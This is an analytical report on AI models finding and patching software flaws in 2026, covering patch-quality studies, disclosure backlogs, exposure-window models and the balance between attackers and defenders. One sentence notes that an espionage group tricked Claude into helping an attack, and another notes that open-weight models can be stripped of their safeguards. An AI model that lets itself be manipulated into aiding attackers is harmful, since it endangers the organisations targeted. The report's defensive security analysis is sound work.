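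A study by the software company 1Password looked much less favorable to AI repair. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that developers had disclosed between March and May 2026. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Each flaw needed changes in several places, and one was a Linux kernel flaw of the kind OpenAI later searched for. The models made 6,480 attempts to patch the flaws, with varying instructions. The researchers left out 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real patch.

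1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0 percent of the remaining patches closed every known route to the flaw without harming the program. Another 20.1 percent closed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program did, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The two models graded the patches themselves, and their verdicts were averaged for each patch.

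The study drew heavy criticism. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for software developers, summarizes a review by Trail of Bits, which found that some instructions told the models to apply the wrong repair or forbade testing. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits calculated that 86 percent of the patches it examined blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not the same as fully repairing the flaw. The firm has a stake in the dispute because FLAWED also criticized patches from an OpenAI project in which Trail of Bits took part.

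Wrong instructions can explain only a small part of the poor result. The models succeeded 15 percent of the time with wrong guidance and only 31 percent of the time when all the guidance was correct. The other objections are harder to dismiss. 1Password itself later acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could achieve. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical blog post, rightly points out that the study has no human success rate for comparison. The paper did examine human repairs on two codebases, and on both the first human repair was also defective.

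The table compares these results with those of DARPA's contest and PatchBench.

| Source | Flaws | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 63 planted in real projects | Patch withstood the teams' proofs and preserved the program's functions | 43 patched (68%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 known flaws in altered code | Patch stopped many crashing inputs and kept normal behavior | 59% for the best agent |
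| Radar Digital | Any the model could find in the Linux kernel | Working exploit, with a proposed patch | 948 flaws |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | 6 recent flaws with complex repairs | Patch closed all known routes and changed nothing else | 26% of patches |

OpenAI's model could look anywhere in the kernel, and flaws it missed were not counted. The models in FLAWED had to repair six specific flaws, chosen because they were hard to repair, and every failure counted. DARPA credited a flaw as patched if any one of seven systems succeeded, while FLAWED averaged the results of thousands of separate attempts. OpenAI also used a newer and more specialized model.

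How patches are checked may matter most. In FLAWED, 86 percent of patches counted as good if they only had to block the supplied exploit, and 26 percent did under the full definition, although the two figures cover different sets of patches. PatchBench found a similar drop, from more than 97 percent to about half. So even if all 948 of OpenAI's patches stop their exploits, many could still need more work. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the program instead of just reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

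### Proofs help both sides

Maintainers have good reason to want proof that automatically reported flaws are real. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the company's project to repair open-source software, reports that models produce many false positives. Engineers from Trail of Bits therefore reviewed every reported problem by hand before a maintainer saw it. In the Linux run, the system reproduced only about three quarters of its suspected flaws, so reporting all of them would have given maintainers almost 600 more flaws to investigate that might not be real.

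But a proof also helps an attacker, as the crash in the photo library did, and a working exploit is the attack itself. The exploit also shows maintainers that the flaw is dangerous and should go near the top of their list. Adding such evidence makes a report more convincing, but it also leaves less work for anyone who steals the report.

This makes the 2021 advice to favor "clearly defensive" techniques hard to apply. DARPA moved toward defense between its two contests. The first rewarded exploits against rivals, while the second required only proofs, which are inputs that trigger a flaw, and rewarded patches more. Writing patches seems to be the most defensive part of the pipeline, but good patches depend partly on good proofs, so a researcher who stopped producing proofs would probably write worse patches. Shen and colleagues exposed many bad patches by generating more crashing inputs,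 although their checks on normal behavior exposed many others. Several of the more accurate contest systems also tested their patches against multiple proofs.

Systems sometimes patched flaws without proof. In one contest project, the same mistake appeared in five places in a single function, and three systems recognized the pattern and repaired instances they had no proof for. Three teams also tried writing patches without any proof at all, but they limited how many they submitted because the risk of error was higher.

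Another hope was that a model might be good at repairing flaws but bad at exploiting them. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 this way. The model turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

Developers can still limit what they publish. In a sample of its Linux exploits, OpenAI found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, and it has withheld the details. DARPA chose to make its contest systems public, and the teams have released all seven as open-source software. Both maintainers and attackers can now run them on the maintainers' code.

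## Getting fixes installed, and whether attackers or defenders gain

In 2026, releasing and installing patches fell far behind finding flaws. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, which runs alongside Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 organizations behind widely used software search that software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model.

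### From suspected flaw to released patch

Anthropic keeps running totals on its disclosure dashboard. On November 2, 2026, they stood as follows, for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
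| Known to be patched | 629 |

Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Some of those 3,225 are probably false alarms. The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic and its partners have also confirmed many flaws that they have not had the capacity to report.

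Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, as far as Anthropic knew. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Many of the reports were also recent, and Anthropic had recorded some of the flaws only two days earlier. However, "patched" here means only that a repaired version exists, and nobody has counted how many organizations such as dentists' offices have installed it.

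In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent. Anthropic attributed the small number partly to timing, since most reports were still early in their 90-day wait. More than five months later, the share patched among flaws of all severities was no higher. The two percentages cover different groups of flaws, and new reports keep lowering the share patched, but timing now looks like a weaker explanation than it did in May.

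Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own programs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is over three times as many as the dashboard shows for open-source projects in a year. These companies have paid staff and don't need to persuade a volunteer to read a stranger's report. But nobody has published how many flaws the companies found and did not fix, so the share they fix is unknown.

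The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the early data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders couldn't check its totals.

They can now check some of them. The dashboard lists public advisories for flaws whose disclosure period has ended, including flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. It also includes a ledger of 7,349 hashes, each a short code calculated from the full description of a finding. A hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the finding is real, and roughly 30,000 of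 the suspected flaws have no entry in the ledger. Schneier's complaint was fair in June, and Anthropic has since addressed about half of it.

### Disclosure under strain

A 90-day wait makes sense if few other people are likely to find the same flaw in that time. Anyone with a similar model can now search the same code, which is a reason to shorten the wait. But maintainers need more time. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They also have to sort through large numbers of poor reports written by AI. In *There's only so much code*, an analysis from Cisco's security research unit Talos, Dontje (2026) finds that the largest vendors are coping for now while open-source projects are being flooded with reports. Including a patch with each report would save maintainers some work, but they would still have to check it, since many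 AI patches stop only the reported crash.

Releasing the patch creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the code before and after the change to find the flaw and work backward to an exploit. Skilled people have long done this by hand. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google has now found attackers using an AI tool that does it with no human involved. Google expects attackers to find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch greatly narrows the search. In another case, researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. A campaign against hundreds of organizations, probably also using AI-built exploits, came four days after disclosure.

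### How long machines stay exposed

A simple model shows what faster exploits do to the exposure window. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that half of the machines still unpatched install the patch every *h* days, so that half remain after *h* days and a quarter after 2*h*. An exploit appears *t* days after the patch. Adding up the unpatched share for every day from then on gives the average exposure per machine:

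exposure = (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*) days,

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

If *h* is 30 days and attackers need 15 days to write the exploit, the average machine is exposed for 31 days. If AI cuts the 15 days to one, exposure rises to 42 days. Attackers then have little more to gain from speed, because even an exploit released with the patch would raise exposure only to 43 days. Defenders have much more to gain, because cutting *h* from 30 days to 10 would reduce exposure to 13 days, even if the exploit still took only one day to write. That is well below the 31 days of exposure when attackers needed 15 days.

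Attackers who exploit a flaw already tend to start soon after its disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) both report on data from the security company Rapid7. The three days in Townsend's title are an average for exploited flaws only, and most flaws are never exploited. For the flaws that are, defenders' remaining gains must come mostly from installing fixes faster. But the share of flaws that organizations fully repaired fell in 2025, from 38 percent the year before, according to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, which sells tools for managing flaws.

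The model underestimates the number of stragglers. With *h* at 30 days, only one machine in 256 would still be unpatched after eight months, and cases like the dentist's office would be rare. But *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that a third of the flaws in a US government list of those known to be exploited date from 2025 or earlier. The model also leaves out zero-days.

### Why infrastructure patches slowly

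Hospitals and utilities can't simply choose a smaller *h*. A hospital cannot restart a scanner while a patient is inside it, and a power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The manufacturer may need to test and approve any change to a medical device or an industrial controller (the computer that opens valves or runs pumps). Some controllers are so old that no patches exist for them. Small water utilities may also have no one assigned to install updates.

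Patches installed in a hurry can cause damage themselves. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, took these failures as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things. But the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence did attribute the National Security Agency's outage to urgent patching. Although this is only one confirmed case, it is enough to explain why a hospital would want to test a patch before installing it.

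Organizations can't rush every patch, so they have to choose which flaws to fix first. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a directive that requires federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the others (CISA, 2026). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* gives three days as the shortest deadline and lists four criteria: whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much damage they could do afterward. If an exploit appeared one day into the three-day period and every machine was patched by the deadline, none would be exposed to it for more than two days. The directive binds only civilian agencies, although CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to follow it, according to AFCEA.

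Many of those operators cannot. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy for industrial companies, argues in *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that when a control system can't be patched in three days, its owner should concentrate on taking it off the internet. This is good advice if attackers keep using the weaknesses they use now. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes an industry report that cites CISA warnings about attackers with AI-written scripts who were getting into industrial controllers through internet connections and outdated software, both familiar problems.

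An unpatched pump controller is much safer if it sits on a separate network that a thief with a stolen office password can't reach. Requiring a second proof of identity at the boundary also helps, as does keeping logs that a detector can use to raise an alarm. In December, CISA also called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

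If all of this fails, the operator needs to keep the water running by hand. In a survey cited in the same industry report, only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) describes similar advice from an operators' group after the November outages. Recovery plans seem to be the cheapest neglected defense here, because they protect against a bad patch as well as an attack.

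Britain's NCSC also wants fewer flaws to reach operators. It warned in May of a coming "patch wave", and Computer Weekly reports that it again urged technology firms to use memory safety and containment. A memory-safe language would have stopped the photo library from overwriting adjacent memory, even with the check missing. But rewriting old software takes years, and in November NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years.

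### Does more searching help attackers or defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the increase can help attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is automated discovery of software flaws. If both sides search only a little, the attacker will probably find flaws that the defender has missed, but if both search exhaustively, the defender will already have found almost everything the attacker can find.

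Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each have a chance *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of each other, and the defender immediately patches every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws left for the attacker | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | nearly 100% |
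| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker's supply of usable flaws peaks at 25 and then shrinks, as Garfinkel and Dafoe would predict. But an attacker may need only one opening, and by that measure defenders gain almost nothing until the search is nearly complete. Two changes to the assumptions matter a great deal. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If a machine never installs patches, better searching by both sides only makes it less safe, because the attacker can use every flaw the attacker finds, which is 99 flaws when the chance of finding each one is 99 percent.

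The argument depends on the number of flaws being finite. Dontje expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through decades of old code and developers use AI to check new code before release. That is plausible for any program that stays the same, but it is much less clear that the surge will level off soon. OpenAI found nearly six times as many serious flaws in Linux in its October search as in its July search, using a stronger model and a bit more than twice the money. Mozilla's 271 fixes were more than ten times the number of flaws it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These results suggest that earlier searches missed most of the flaws. New code, including faulty patches, also adds more.

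*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses mathematical models to study several parts of the contest between attackers and defenders. It concludes that better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders. It also concludes that installing patches faster could matter more than either. The paper was written before AI models could do most of this work, so its ranking is more useful than its specific numbers. The exposure model above supports the same conclusion, but that support is less independent than it may seem because both treat patching as a race.

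Access to source code gives a company an advantage over attackers when the code is private, and this may be part of why such companies have done well in 2026. Open-source software offers defenders no such advantage, because attackers can see the same code. A hospital that only uses a supplier's software gains nothing directly from the supplier's access to the source, and it still has to install the patch.

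An attacker may need only one flaw to get into a network, but must then take many more steps, and a single good alarm can expose the whole attack. This advantage for defenders shrinks as attacks get faster. In the campaign that began four days after disclosure, one intruder gained control over an organization's network within minutes of getting in.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting access to strong models is meant to give defenders time, but Anthropic said that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. How long the head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of their safeguards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how far these models lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the estimate holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match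 it in October or November 2026.

Six or seven months is an upper limit. Attackers may need less time if they steal a model or trick a public one into helping, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025. Still, six months is long enough for two 90-day disclosure periods, and in the exposure model with *h* at 30 days, only about 2 percent of machines would remain unpatched six months after a release.

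But much of the time goes to the steps before a release. By early November, near the end of the estimated head start, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Companies with their own security staff used the period much better. Restricted access therefore seems to have protected well-funded software far more than the volunteer projects that the same companies rely on. A longer head start would help those projects only if somebody also paid for reviewing and patching.

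### Exploitation has risen much more slowly

So far, exploitation has not surged along with discovery, as it should have if AI-found flaws were mostly helping attackers. Rosendahl compared published flaws with additions to CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Published flaws rose 105 percent from a year earlier, while additions to the catalog rose 37 percent, not much more than the 30 percent rise of the year before. The number of exploited flaws per published flaw therefore fell by about a third. Zero-days remain a minority, with 29 percent of the 2026 flaws in the catalog entering it on the day of publication, only slightly more than in 2025.

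Microsoft's releases show the same gap. Talos counted three exploited flaws among the 975 that Microsoft announced in September. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports one among 1,415 in October, and notes that Talos recommends products from Cisco, its parent company, for the period before patching. The October count is weak evidence because Talos published it on the day Microsoft released the patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that, in a separate count for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

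These numbers have several possible explanations. Attackers may have no use for most of the new flaws, or they may already have enough old ones. Detection also takes time, and the catalog can include only attacks that somebody noticed. But current AI attack tools are so noisy that large-scale exploitation would be hard to miss for long. Townsend reports that AI appeared in only 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. There is fairly good evidence that the surge in new flaws had not caused a matching rise in attacks by October. That evidence is little help in predicting what happens once tools that turn patches into exploits become common, because attackers could then use any of those thousands of patches to build one.

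The surge of patches prompted by AI may be easing. Hendrix and Faler cite a November 9 report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that it had peaked. Four days later, the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. That doesn't contradict Torvalds, because a yearly total keeps growing even when the monthly rate falls. Hendrix and Faler also cite a warning from Anthropic's deputy security chief that a "tsunami" was still a few months away, with too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Anthropic can see its unreleased models, whereas Torvalds sees the patches that reach Linux, but Anthropic also sells security tools and so has an interest in such warnings. Both could be right if each new generation of models finds flaws the last one missed, because patches would then peak once per generation.
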